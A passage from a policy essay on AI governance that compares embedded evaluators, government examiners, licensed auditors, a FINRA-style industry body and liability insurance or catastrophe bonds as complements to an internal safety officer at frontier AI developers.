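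A team with METR's access at Anthropic could probably find the 14 missing jobs. It might do so faster than a safety officer with a small staff, and its findings would reach the public. But the team would have a right to publish a report, not a duty to tell the authority within a day that management has refused to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this kind of access may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight in their decisions. The companies also choose their evaluators and could decline to renew an arrangement that had embarrassed them.

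Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those inspectors work for an authority that can give orders, and the bank does not choose them. ARI proposes a government team of this kind for AI developers. The team's examiners would have to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that neither federal standards nor the company's framework covered.

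Of these alternatives, only such a team could largely replace the safety officer's external report. The government would have to pay for it and compete with developers for staff. Even then, an officer inside the company might hear of a problem before the examiners knew to look for it, and she could raise small problems with management without involving the government.

### Auditors, and who chooses them

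An outside audit can cover the whole company, including how it made a release decision. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest of four levels and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An auditor at the top level could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels unachievable for now. The board would receive the full report, and in some cases a regulator would too.

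They also want conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them fail. Suppose an auditor had approved the developer's internal controls in January on the assumption that the monitoring program recorded every job. The tester's discovery on 1 March would undermine that conclusion only if somebody told the auditor. A safety officer with a duty to pass on the tester's warnings would do so, but a company that preferred to keep its clean report might not.

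In the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, law professor Gabriel Weil objects to proposals that would let developers choose and pay their own auditors from a pool of government-licensed private verifiers. A verifier that wants to keep its clients has a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version that would protect certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, which would make lenient certification even more valuable to them.

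Weil's objection is strongest when one verifier depends on one developer for much of its income. Changing who chooses the verifier would help. Under ARI's plan, the government would carry out all examinations at first. If enough competent verifiers emerged, each developer would eventually have two for each type of risk, one chosen by the company and one assigned by the government. A lenient verifier would then risk an embarrassing comparison with the other. Brundage and colleagues would limit job moves between developers and auditors, require disclosure of financial ties and create a body to oversee the auditors.

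None of these changes would bring an auditor in on the day of a dispute. Auditors can tell whether the safety officer has been doing her job, and they can use her records to decide where to look, so auditors and a safety officer work better together than either does alone.

### An industry body on the model of FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which questioned MF Global, is a private body that the SEC oversees. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned a similar body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, but The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they intend to launch it without government oversight.

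A Chinese summary of that reporting, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned organization's likely tasks, which include setting rules on how developers report safety incidents, setting standards for meeting existing voluntary promises, and accrediting auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. They did not expect to include Meta at first, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

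*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes a version closer to FINRA. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Members' fees would let the body pay market wages, which government agencies often cannot. Developers could also lend it safety staff to help write audit rules. The danger is that the companies would control their own regulator. The paper argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying, and that with a formal body they would at least do so in public. This is a fair point if a government supervises the body, but much less persuasive if none does.

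An industry body could give safety officers a shared professional standard like the one actuaries have, and examine and accredit candidates for the post. But it would depend on companies to send it bad news, and in the invented case the company sincerely believes it has none. Unless a law gave the body power over its members, an officer's report would still have to go to a government authority.

### Insurance as a test of safety

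Weil would replace auditors chosen by developers with mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the danger may have to pay for the damage, so it has a reason to examine the company carefully. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance is unlikely to work unless developers are also liable for the harm they cause. If courts would not hold a developer liable, its insurer would owe nothing and have little reason to care how safe the model was.

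Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory government programme in which every developer above a certain size pays a fee for each training run. The fee would reflect the estimated risk, which independent experts would help to model. Trout suggests basing the fee on effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Developers would then pay for a model's risk before the model existed, when people know least about that risk.

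Insurers would have much less reason than the public to prevent losses far above their policy limits. If a policy covered $1 billion and a catastrophe cost $100 billion, the insurer would bear only 1% of the loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests raising more money through catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors would put money into a separate fund and receive a regular return from the developer, but they could lose some or all of that money if a defined catastrophe happened. Because investors could trade the bonds, prices might react to bad news within hours, but only if the news was public.

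Insurers and bondholders would not normally learn about 14 missing log entries, which have caused no loss, unless the company told them. A safety officer's warnings would be valuable evidence that they could demand to see. But this could put pressure on the officer. If a serious warning raised the annual premium from $20 million to $25 million, the company would save $5 million a year by persuading her not to write it. A fee based only on computing power would avoid that problem, but it would give a developer no discount for listening to its safety officer.
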